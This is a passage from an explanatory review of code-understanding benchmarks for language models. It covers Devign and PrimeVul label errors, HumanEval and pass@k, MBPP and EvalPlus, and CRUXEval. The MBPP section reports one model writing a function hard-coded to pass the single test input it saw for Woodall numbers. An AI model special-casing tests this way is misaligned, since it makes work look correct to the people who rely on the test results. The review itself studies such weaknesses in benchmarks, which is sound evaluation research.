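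Kitsios and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 fell by only 3 points on average. They conclude that general language models cope better with new functionalities. This may be true, but the test was much milder, because the models had no training on the task and a functionality counted as familiar if the prompt's two worked examples came from it. Their F1 was also low throughout, between 59 and 70, and it is hard to know how much of the shortfall was due to wrong reference answers.

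Programs from coding exercises, such as those in POJ-104, have more reliable labels, because automatic tests have checked that each solution works. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul recommend such datasets for large-scale work, with some caveats. They also used seven embedding models to score pairs of programs for similarity. A random clone pair scored higher than a random non-clone pair more than 99% of the time on POJ-104, and between 73% and 81% of the time on a balanced version of BigCloneBench. The better labels probably explain much of the difference, but solutions to different exercises are also easy to tell apart by topic. Kapoor and Khan found that embedding models often rank a faulty copy of a function above the working one, so near-perfect results on POJ-104 don't show that a model can recognise when two programs behave the same way.

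### Devign's labels

Devign, too, labels something its annotators did not judge directly. Its makers searched the histories of two projects for commits (recorded changes to the code) whose messages contained security-related words, and annotators decided which commits fixed a vulnerability. The dataset labels the earlier version of every function changed by those fixes as vulnerable, although many fixes also alter sound functions. For example, a programmer may stop a function from writing past the end of a block of memory by adding a parameter for the block's size. Every function that calls it must then change too, so the dataset labels those callers vulnerable as well.

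Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. Two security researchers studied each fix and any public report of the flaw. In Devign, they found that 47 of the 100 functions were the source of a vulnerability and 50 were wrongly labelled, and they could not decide on the other three. Of the 50 that were wrongly labelled, 27 came from commits that had nothing to do with a vulnerability, 19 had changed because of a fix elsewhere, and four contained unrelated edits such as changes in spacing.

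*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an even lower estimate. Three annotators judged only 24% of the labels correct in a sample of 50 functions. Much of the gap between the two estimates is probably due to different rules for judging labels. Ding and colleagues rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions, whereas Risse and colleagues accepted a label if the flaw could have been fixed in either the function or its caller.

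These errors limit what even a perfect detector could score. About 48% of Devign's functions are labeled "vulnerable". If 47% of those labels are right, and all the "not vulnerable" labels are too, a perfect detector would agree with about 75% of the dataset's labels. With the lower estimate of 24%, it would agree with about 64%. CodeBERT's accuracy of 62.08% in CodeXGLUE is therefore hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a perfect detector would score.

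### Functions that need their callers

Even with correct labels, a model given only a function may not have enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function that divides by a parameter called `num_splits`. If the parameter is zero, the program crashes, which an attacker could exploit. But if every caller checks for zero first, there is no vulnerability.

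Across the three datasets, the researchers confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable. Recognizing the vulnerability always required information from outside the function, usually about its arguments or other functions it calls. The researchers also tried to invent surrounding code that would make 90 functions labelled secure vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of them.

A function's code may not show for certain whether it is vulnerable, but it can still contain useful evidence. A missing check for zero is suspicious, and an experienced reviewer could rank functions by risk without seeing their callers. A benchmark could reward that kind of judgement, but Devign's yes-or-no labels don't. If two functions lack the same check and only one has a caller that can pass zero, their correct labels differ because of code that the model isn't shown.

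High scores on such a task are therefore suspicious. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, without any information about word order or structure. Its accuracy on Devign was 63.2%, about the same as CodeBERT's in CodeXGLUE and 4.4 points below the best published result they found. On BigVul, a larger dataset of C and C++ functions, its F1 was 86%, compared with 96% for the best system. On a third dataset, DiverseVul, its F1 was 11%, compared with 48% for the best system, so word counts alone don't explain every published score.

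CodeXGLUE's split of Devign may make such shortcuts easier. It assigns functions to the training and test sets at random, so a model can train on later code and be tested on earlier code. One commit may also fix the same mistake in several functions, some of which end up in the training set and others in the test set. Ding and colleagues found that only 0.6% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies, but near-copies, such as functions with the same mistake, can also reveal answers.

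### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, PrimeVul, to avoid these problems. They combined BigVul, DiverseVul and two other collections, but left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They kept a function as vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

- It was the only function that the security fix changed.
- The official description of the vulnerability names the function, or names its file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

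A manual check found that 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others, with no exact duplicates. The most recent 10% form the test set, and functions from the same commit are always in the same split.

StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, had an F1 of 68.26% when trained and tested on the older BigVul dataset, but 3.09% when tested on PrimeVul. This drop overstates the effect of better test labels, because the model was still trained on BigVul's wrong ones. After training on PrimeVul, its F1 was 18.05%. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, at 2.7% of the test set, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector. The new labels, the removal of duplicates and the split by date may all have contributed to the fall, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

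PrimeVul's paired test gives clearer evidence about shortcuts. A model judges a function before and after its fix and gets credit only if it is right about both versions. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, and the topic and most of the names are the same, so the model can't use those to tell them apart. GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, judged both versions correctly in 12.94% of the pairs, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. GPT-4 did worse because it usually gave both versions the same answer, and in 54.26% of the pairs it called both vulnerable.

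GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is little evidence of what newer models can do. The paired test also shares a flaw with the earlier datasets, because it still doesn't give the model the code that calls the function. In the `num_splits` example, the repaired function would check for zero, but the earlier version is vulnerable only if a caller can pass zero.

### Newer models with the missing context

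Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCONTEXTBENCH*, measured how much the surrounding code helps a more recent model. Their benchmark contains 111 commits that introduced a vulnerability, which they selected from 307 candidates by checking each project's history by hand. The candidates came from existing datasets and an automatic tracing method. For each selected commit, they marked the code a reader needs to recognise the flaw, such as the path an attacker's input takes.

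GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27.0% of samples when it saw only the lines that the commit changed, and in 75.1% when it also saw the marked code. This agrees with the finding that most vulnerabilities can't be judged from a single function. It also suggests that the model was not simply recalling published vulnerabilities, since it could have done that from the changed lines alone. But part of the improvement may have come from the way the extra code was selected, because the people who chose it already knew the answer and their selection pointed towards the flaw.

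Li and colleagues also had seven models search the projects and decide whether each commit introduced a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 was right most often, in 76.6% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick least often, in 17.1%. But every commit in the benchmark is vulnerable, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. A model's accuracy also had little to do with how much of the relevant code it cited. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 74.8% of cases but cited only 13.6% of that code on average, while Kimi K3 was right in 55.5% and cited 35.5%.

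## HumanEval: writing functions that pass tests

OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021. The benchmark checks code by running it, so nobody has to label the code by hand. A model reads the description of a small Python function and writes the function, and a program then tests it on inputs with known outputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a GPT model further trained on public Python files from GitHub.

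The benchmark has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

### From prompt to verdict

A problem consists of a signature (the function's name and parameters), a docstring (the description at the top of a Python function), a reference solution and the tests. The model sees only the signature and the docstring. This is one of the problems, slightly shortened:

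```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements that are in even positions.

    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) => 12
    solution([30, 13, 24, 321]) => 0
    """
```

The model continues the text from there, and generation stops when it begins something new, such as another function. A correct continuation is:

```python
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

Here `lst[::2]` takes every second element, starting with the first. The description omits the fact that Python numbers positions from 0, so the model has to have learned this in training or infer it from the first example, where 5 and 7 add up to 12.

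A test program then joins the prompt to the continuation and runs the result. Suppose a model writes `return sum(lst[::2])`, which omits the "odd" condition. For [5, 8, 7, 1] this still returns 12, because 5 and 7 are both odd. For [30, 13, 24, 321] it returns 54 instead of 0, so the model fails the problem and gets no partial credit. OpenAI's published test program records each attempt as "passed", "failed" or "timed out".

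Generated code can do harm, for example by deleting files. Chen and colleagues therefore ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine and blocks most network connections. In the published benchmark, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the code so users would read a safety warning before enabling it.

The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved this problem in about 17% of attempts. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but in only 0.5% of attempts to write one that decodes a string by undoing a rotation of each group of three characters.

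### Why run the code instead of comparing its text

A wrong program can get a high overlap score on CodeXGLUE. For example, changing one character in the correct answer above, from `== 1` to `== 0`, makes the function add up the even elements instead of the odd ones.

Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's answers to the HumanEval problems and compared the scores of right and wrong programs. They plotted the results for four randomly chosen problems. In each case the two distributions overlapped considerably, so no BLEU threshold would have separated working programs from failing ones. They also point out that human developers judge code by running tests, which the code usually has to pass before it is added to a project.

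### The pass@k metric

Codex generates text partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. HumanEval's metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests for a problem, averaged over problems.

Chen and colleagues generated n programs per problem, usually 200, and counted the number c that passed. They then calculated how likely a random selection of k of these programs was to include a correct one. They could have measured pass@5 by generating only five programs per problem and checking whether any passed, but each problem would then have contributed either 0 or 1, and the score would have varied a lot between runs.

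There are C(n, k) ways to select k programs from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong programs. The estimate for one problem is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, C(7, 5) = 21 contain no correct program, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when a model solves a problem with probability p. Substituting the observed rate of 0.3 for p, with k = 5, gives 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.832. This would be exact if the model's true success rate were 0.3, but 0.3 is only an estimate from ten programs, and random errors in that estimate make the result too low on average.

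A smaller case shows the bias. Suppose that a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A researcher who generates two programs will get one of three results:

| Correct programs | Probability | Selection formula | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The simple formula is equivalent to drawing programs from the pool with replacement, which can waste an attempt by drawing the same wrong program twice. The selection formula uses only selections of k different programs. Each selection amounts to k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average failure rate over every possible selection also has expected value (1 − p)^k.

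The choice of k affects what the score means. A high pass@100 shows that a model can produce a correct program within 100 attempts, but finding that program requires the tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each and 77.5% with 100. Chen and colleagues also picked one of the 100 programs for each problem without using the tests, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, and this solved 44.5% of the problems.

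*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2's score rose from 45.2% at pass@1 to 92.0% at pass@8. The pass@1 score is more informative as a test of understanding, because a programmer who had understood such a short description would rarely need eight attempts.

### From 28.8% to saturation

HumanEval was hard for language models in 2021. With one program per problem, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, the open model GPT-J, whose training data included some code, solved 11.4%, and the largest Codex model solved 28.8%. With 100 programs per problem, the same Codex model solved 70.2%.

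OpenAI stopped updating *simple evals*, its public collection of test results, for new models in July 2025. The last HumanEval scores in it are close to the maximum. GPT-4.1 scored 94.5% and o4-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 99.3%. The larger reasoning model o3 scored only 88.4% at its highest setting, although it did better than o4-mini on tests of general knowledge and science. The larger model was probably not much worse at writing short functions, so the gap may have more to do with the form of its replies. Either way, HumanEval was no longer useful for ranking the strongest models.

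Some developers still use HumanEval to test base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), a technical report, gives scores of 69.5%, 76.8% and 79.4% for three base models, so the benchmark can still distinguish between models of this kind.

### MBPP

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, by Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google, introduced a similar benchmark at about the same time, called MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems, each with a solution and three tests. Most of the problem descriptions are only one sentence long. Unlike in HumanEval, the prompt always includes the tests that the model's program must pass. The largest model tested, with 137 billion parameters, wrote 80 programs for each test problem, and at least one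 of them was correct for 59.6% of the problems.

Some problems were described too vaguely to solve reliably. One asked only for the number of squares in a rectangle. Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 of the problems by hand. On 100 problems with both original and edited versions, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79% after editing, so some of its earlier failures were due to flaws in the questions.

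Showing a model the tests also lets it write code that works only on the test inputs. For one problem, a model had to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of the three tests used a Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that returned True for 383 and False for everything else. Austin and colleagues found that such cases were very rare.

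Incomplete programs were more common. Another problem asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test used a string with more than two occurrences, so a function that removed all of them passed. To estimate how often this happened, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had passed the original tests on 33 of these problems but passed the harder tests on only 29, which suggests that about 12% of its apparent successes were wrong.

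### Wrong programs that pass HumanEval

HumanEval has the same problem. One of its tasks is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program equivalent to this one:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the shared elements and sorts them. The third turns them back into a set, which doesn't preserve their order. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], which are among HumanEval's tests, the program correctly returns [2, 3]. But if both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. Python stores a small set of whole numbers in eight slots, using the remainder after division by 8 to choose the slot. The number 8 has remainder 0, so it comes first. Numbers below 8 come out in ascending order, which makes the program look correct.

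Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used this example to introduce EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and had it suggest about 30 new inputs that might expose errors. A second program then made about 1,000 variations on these inputs, such as by changing a number by 1, repeating part of a string, or removing an item from a list. The changes kept each input's type, so a function that expected a list of numbers still received one.

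Some of the new inputs could still be invalid. If a description covers only positive numbers, a correct program may do anything when given −1. Liu and colleagues therefore added input conditions, such as `n > 0`, to 83 of the problems and discarded inputs that violated them. They ran the reference solution on the remaining inputs and compared its outputs with those of the model's program. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

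This method needs correct reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One date-checking function contains the condition `month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition is true for the 31st of any month, and the function rejects 31 December as invalid. None of the original tests used such a date. The new tests would have rejected correct programs if they had relied on this reference, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions.

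Almost every score fell across the 26 models tested. The table shows how many problems four of these models solved when they wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next token.

| Problems solved, out of 164 | Original tests | HumanEval+ | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 7 |

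About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests was therefore wrong. The ranking also changed. ChatGPT matched WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but scored below both on HumanEval+.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that weak tests can put models in the wrong order, but their other results make the evidence look weaker. When the models chose tokens partly at random, Phind-CodeLlama's pass@1 was already higher than ChatGPT's on the original tests (71.6% against 69.4%), and ChatGPT stayed well ahead of WizardCoder-CodeLlama on HumanEval+ (62.5% against 54.5%). The fall in scores is a more reliable finding than the new order, which depends on a handful of programs.

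The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a small version of HumanEval+, with about 16 tests per problem. They kept tests that ran different branches of the reference solution, caught errors planted in it, or had exposed wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this version, close to its 76.2% on the full set. When they chose tests only to cover the same branches as the full set, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, not far below its 88.4% on the original HumanEval. Tests can therefore run nearly all of a program's code and still miss most of its errors.

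Researchers have since extended MBPP in the same way. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the result, MBPP+, has 378 problems with about 104 added tests each.

The extra tests still catch errors in 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that leading models score at least 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to noise in the datasets. That may be true of the original tests, but in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which used 540 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, about 10% of generated solutions passed the original tests and failed the added ones. The study excluded two further problems because their reference solutions failed the added tests, so the extended benchmarks contain some noise too.

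*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) examined the errors of leading models on 24 HumanEval problems. Between 3% and 12% of first attempts failed the extended tests, mostly because of ordinary logic errors. One of the problems asks for the number of even and odd palindromes from 1 to n. A typical wrong answer used `range(1, n)`, which in Python stops at n − 1. The models may have copied "range(1, n)" from the problem's description, where it is followed by the word "inclusive", without adjusting it for Python.

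Larger collections of problems also have weak tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), the coding agent Codex (a later product with the same name as the 2021 model) checked 20,375 submitted programs and found 589 buggy ones that the official tests had accepted.

### What a pass shows

A model solves a HumanEval problem by turning a short description into code that passes the tests. The descriptions average 231 characters, according to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026). The model never has to work out what someone else's function does.

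Writing code arguably requires understanding it, because to write the last line of a function correctly, a model has to take account of what the earlier lines have done to the variables. This argument is more convincing for unusual problems than for common ones, where a model can reproduce a pattern it has seen many times. Austin and colleagues found signs of such pattern-matching in their models' failures on MBPP. One problem was to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, but a model wrote a function that returned the largest digit, which is the answer to a more common exercise with similar wording. That function failed the tests, but when a familiar solution passes, the tests can't show whether the model understood it or merely repeated it.

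Chen and colleagues tested the limits of Codex's ability on problems it was unlikely to have seen. They wrote 13 simple operations on strings, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character, and combined them into longer descriptions. Each added operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three. They argue that a human programmer who can combine two such steps should be able to combine any number. The steep decline suggests that Codex had not learned a reliable general method for combining steps, although people also make more mistakes in longer tasks.

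Codex also confused which operation applied to which variable. It was asked to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of all four numbers, including `z`, but its program left `w` unchanged and returned `z * w`. With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the correct result is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the program returns 12. Codex is a 2021 model, and current models handle descriptions of this length far better.

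The same paper contains a small test of reading code. Chen and colleagues trained another version of the model, Codex-D, to write a docstring for a given function. They graded ten docstrings per problem by hand and judged 20.3% to be accurate and complete. The comparable model for writing code, Codex-S, solved 32.2% of the problems at the same setting. The gap doesn't show that reading code is harder than writing it, partly because the docstrings in the training data were often poor. Codex-D often left out an important detail, or invented a task that fitted the function's name but was unrelated to its code.

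Hand grading is slow, which may be why the main benchmark tests only writing code. Later versions test other skills too. *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) uses HumanEvalPack, which adds repairing and explaining code to the original task. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024) has a model solve a problem and then use its own solution to solve a harder one. More than 20 models had difficulty with the second step, including models that did well on the original problems.

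A pass on HumanEval also does not show whether the model remembered a leaked answer, or whether it would still succeed if the prompt were reworded without changing its meaning. The ReCode benchmark tests the effect of such rewording. Some models that do well on HumanEval do much worse on CRUXEval, where they have to state what a finished function returns.

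## Predicting a program's output or input

The reference answers for output prediction come from running the program, so annotators can't introduce errors. Researchers had tested neural networks on output prediction years before CRUXEval made it a standard benchmark.

### Early experiments

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever trained a small neural network to read short Python programs one character at a time and give their output. They generated the programs at random from simple arithmetic, assignments, conditions and single loops. One program sets a variable to 8,584, adds 920 to it eight times in a loop, then adds 1,500 and 7,567 and prints 25011.

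The network started with no knowledge of Python or digits, and the programs had no purpose that a name could reveal, so the usual surface cues were no help. But Zaremba and Sutskever measured accuracy per character and supplied the correct earlier digits before each prediction, so their results aren't comparable with later ones. The wrong answer 25012, for example, would have earned credit for four of its five digits.

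Austin and colleagues used MBPP to test whether their 137-billion-parameter model could follow code in addition to writing it. They asked the model to predict what a problem's reference solution would return on a test input, and varied what the prompt contained.

| Contents of the prompt | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Code | 16.4% |
| Description of the task | 17.6% |
| Two other inputs with their outputs | 27.2% |
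| Description and two examples | 28.6% |
| Code and two examples | 28.8% |

Adding the code to the examples raised accuracy by less than two points, even though the code completely determines the answer. The model apparently relied on patterns in the examples instead of working through the program.

One possible reason is that the model had to answer immediately. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained a model of about the same size to first write a trace showing each line as it ran and the variables' values after it. They called this working space a scratchpad. They tested the model on 212 MBPP tasks with short enough traces, and counted a task as solved only if the model predicted all three of the task's outputs correctly.

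After training on the same set of about 17,000 extra programs, the model that wrote traces solved 17.3% of the tasks, and one that answered directly solved 5.1%. With further training data, the trace-writing model solved 26.6%, while the best direct model solved 10.3%. The trace-writing model got 46.0% of the individual outputs right, and for 41.9% its whole trace was right too, so it seldom reached a correct output through an incorrect trace.

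### How CRUXEval makes and marks its problems

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) used Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, to write the test programs for *CRUXEval*. They gave the model the name of a Python method, such as `zfill`, which pads a string with zeros. The model wrote a function that used the method, along with five inputs. This produced about 102,000 functions across 69 string, list and dictionary methods.

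Gu and colleagues wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes. They removed functions that used decimal numbers, behaved randomly or ran for more than two seconds. Most operations on whole numbers had to include a number no greater than 3, so that a model wouldn't fail just because it was bad at arithmetic. They then drew 800 functions at random from those that passed these filters, each 3 to 13 lines long and with one input and output.

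A benchmark written by Code Llama might favour Code Llama. To check, Gu and colleagues built trial sets with other models, and the ranking of the three models they compared stayed the same. GPT-3.5 wrote easier problems than Code Llama, apparently because it chose more predictable inputs, such as "abcde" rather than "mai2!".

Each of the 800 functions serves for both output prediction and input prediction. This is one of the paper's examples, slightly rewritten:

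```python
def f(text):
    without_a = text.rstrip("a")
    return without_a.rstrip("e")
```

The function removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e" from the end of what remains. For "xxxxaaee" it returns "xxxxaa". The string doesn't end in "a", so only the second step changes it. Given "xxxxaa" as the output, GPT-4 proposed the input "xxxxaae", which also works. Adding one or more "e"s to the output always gives a correct input, but copying the output unchanged fails, since `f("xxxxaa")` returns "xxxx". A comparison with the stored input would mark all but one of the correct answers wrong, so the benchmark runs the function on the model's input and checks whether it returns the given output.

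The same rule makes some problems easy. Another function returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1,000 and "Not found" for all others, so nearly any large number is a correct input for "Not found". Predicting the output was harder for GPT-4, which answered that 6173 gives "Half Life" even when it wrote out its steps.

### A list that grows while the loop runs

A second example from the paper, here with its variables renamed, shows how a model can understand each line of a function and still get the result wrong:

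```python
def f(items):
    n = len(items)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

In Python, negative positions count from the end of a list, so `items[-1]` is the last item. For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], `n` is 5 and `i` runs from −4 to −1. Each step copies one item to the end of the list, which changes what the next negative position refers to.

| i | List before the step | Item copied | List after the step |
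|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] |
| −3 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] | 3 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] |
| −2 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6] |
| −1 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6] | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] |

GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. The last four items are what the loop would copy if every position still referred to the original list. GPT-4 got the loop's range and the meaning of negative positions right, but its answer does not account for the list growing.

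The input question for this function takes much less work. For a list of n items, the loop runs n − 1 times and produces a list of 2n − 1 items, with the original items still at the front. An output of nine items must therefore come from a list of five, so the answer is the first five items of the output. GPT-4 got this wrong too, answering [2, 6, 1], which would produce only five items.

Predicting an input more often requires knowing a general fact about the function than tracing its full execution. Gu and colleagues found almost no relation between how hard a function's output was to predict and how hard its input was to predict. However, models that scored higher on one task also tended to score higher on the other. This is some evidence that both tasks draw on a common ability, although larger models tend to do better at most things.

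### What models scored, and where they failed

Gu and colleagues tested models both with immediate answers and with prompts that told them to write out their reasoning first.

| Correct on the first attempt (%) | Output, immediate | Output, with steps | Input, immediate | Input, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
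| GPT-4 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 67.1 | 74.8 |

These results are for models from 2023. The best models of 2026 score about 99%, although they do worse when researchers change the inputs. Writing out steps helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more with outputs than with inputs, probably because a model can find an output by following the program in order, while finding an input may mean working backwards or trying several candidates.

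Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on traces from more than 120 million Python functions, also benefits from writing out steps. *CWM* (FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reports that the model predicted 66.6% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly when it answered at once and 87.7% when it wrote a full trace. Reasoning in ordinary language raised the score to 94.3% but used more than twice as much text as the traces.

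Misleading names seem to have caused some of GPT-4's remaining errors. Every function in the benchmark is named `f`, which removes the most obvious cue, and replacing the variable names with neutral ones changed Code Llama 34B's scores by two points or less. But GPT-4 failed on a function consisting of the line `return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`, where `prefix` is "hymi" and `s` is a longer string that begins with "hymi". The call removes `s` only if `prefix` starts with it, so it returns "hymi" unchanged. GPT-4 removed "hymi" from the longer string instead, even with its steps written out.

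Other errors may have little to do with understanding programs. Rahmani (2026) reports in *Debugging Code World Models* that, in the Code World Model's results on CRUXEval, strings were 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of those the model got wrong. He attributes this to the way a language model's input is divided into chunks called tokens. "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model that has to split the string at "-." may fail to find it.

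To separate strings from other causes of difficulty, Rahmani had the model work through nested calls, in which each function receives the previous one's result. With five nested calls on numbers, lists and other non-string data, it got all 70 problems right. With five calls on strings, it got 25% right, although it averaged 95.3% on those functions one at a time. If mistakes at each step were independent, it would have got about 79% right. The larger drop may be because each change to a string makes the next harder to read, but the string functions may also have been harder in other ways. In either case, a CRUXEval score partly measures how well a model handles characters.

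### High HumanEval scores without better prediction

WizardCoder and Phind are versions of Code Llama 34B that their developers trained further on data generated by GPT models. Both beat Code Llama by more than 20 percentage points on HumanEval, according to the scores that Gu and colleagues collected, but had no advantage over it on CRUXEval.

| CRUXEval, immediate answers (%) | Output prediction | Input prediction |
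|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1 | 46.5 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Phind v2 34B | 38.3 | 47.9 |

The choice of the benchmark's 800 functions adds an uncertainty of about 1.5 points to each score, so Phind's small lead on input prediction could be due to chance. Phi-1, a much smaller model trained on similar data, also beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval.

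The further training had evidently improved the models' ability to write short functions from descriptions without improving their ability to follow code. A gain on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence of a gain in understanding, especially when the training data resembles the test. Among models without this kind of training, the two scores tended to rise together, so HumanEval does provide some information about understanding. But the scores can diverge when developers train for only one of the tasks.

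Specialised training can also raise a CRUXEval score considerably, and such a gain doesn't establish a general improvement. Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on about 140,000 problems made in the same way as the benchmark, and it then matched GPT-4's accuracy at predicting both outputs and inputs when GPT-4 answered without reasoning first. Half of the training problems used functions from the benchmark with different inputs, which made the test easier, but accuracy still levelled off below 70%.

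### Eighteen more languages

CRUXEval covers only Python. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) translated its functions into 18 other languages, including Java, C++ and Rust, to create *CRUXEVAL-X*. They used fixed rules to translate the types and test cases, and language models to translate the functions. A program then ran each translation on its test and returned any errors to the model for correction. They corrected 38 nearly finished problems by hand, which gave them 500 problems available in all 19 languages.

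GPT-4o's scores varied fairly little between languages. On output prediction they ranged from 70.8% in Racket to 77.6% in JavaScript, and on input prediction from 64.6% in C++ to 75.4% in Go. This suggests that GPT-4o's skill wasn't tied to Python's syntax. But the problems are translations of simple Python functions, so they rarely depend on features particular to the other languages, such as Rust's rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data. Requiring each problem to work in every language probably also removed some of the most distinctive cases.

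Low scores in this benchmark are harder to interpret. Phi-1, which was trained only on Python code, found a correct input for 11.8% of the Python problems and 23.6% of the Perl ones. Xu and colleagues take such results as a sign that models can generalise to unfamiliar languages. But Phi-1 probably didn't understand Perl better than Python. Some of its correct answers may have come from crude guesses that happened to work, such as copying the output.

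### Whether better prediction improves other work

If output prediction measures an ability that programming depends on, training a model to predict better should also make it better at programming. *CWM* tested this on smaller models with 8 billion parameters each. The models had the same initial training and the same amount of further training, but the further training used different mixtures of data. The last column of the table gives the share of problems solved in SWE-bench Verified, which has a model repair real faults in open-source projects.

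| Special data in the further training | Output prediction (%) | Input prediction (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding the traces raised output prediction scores by 29 points but input prediction scores by less than 6, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to running programs forwards, the skill that traces teach. Repair scores barely changed, differing by 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. They improved when the training data included code changes from GitHub, and again when it included recordings of agents working in software projects.

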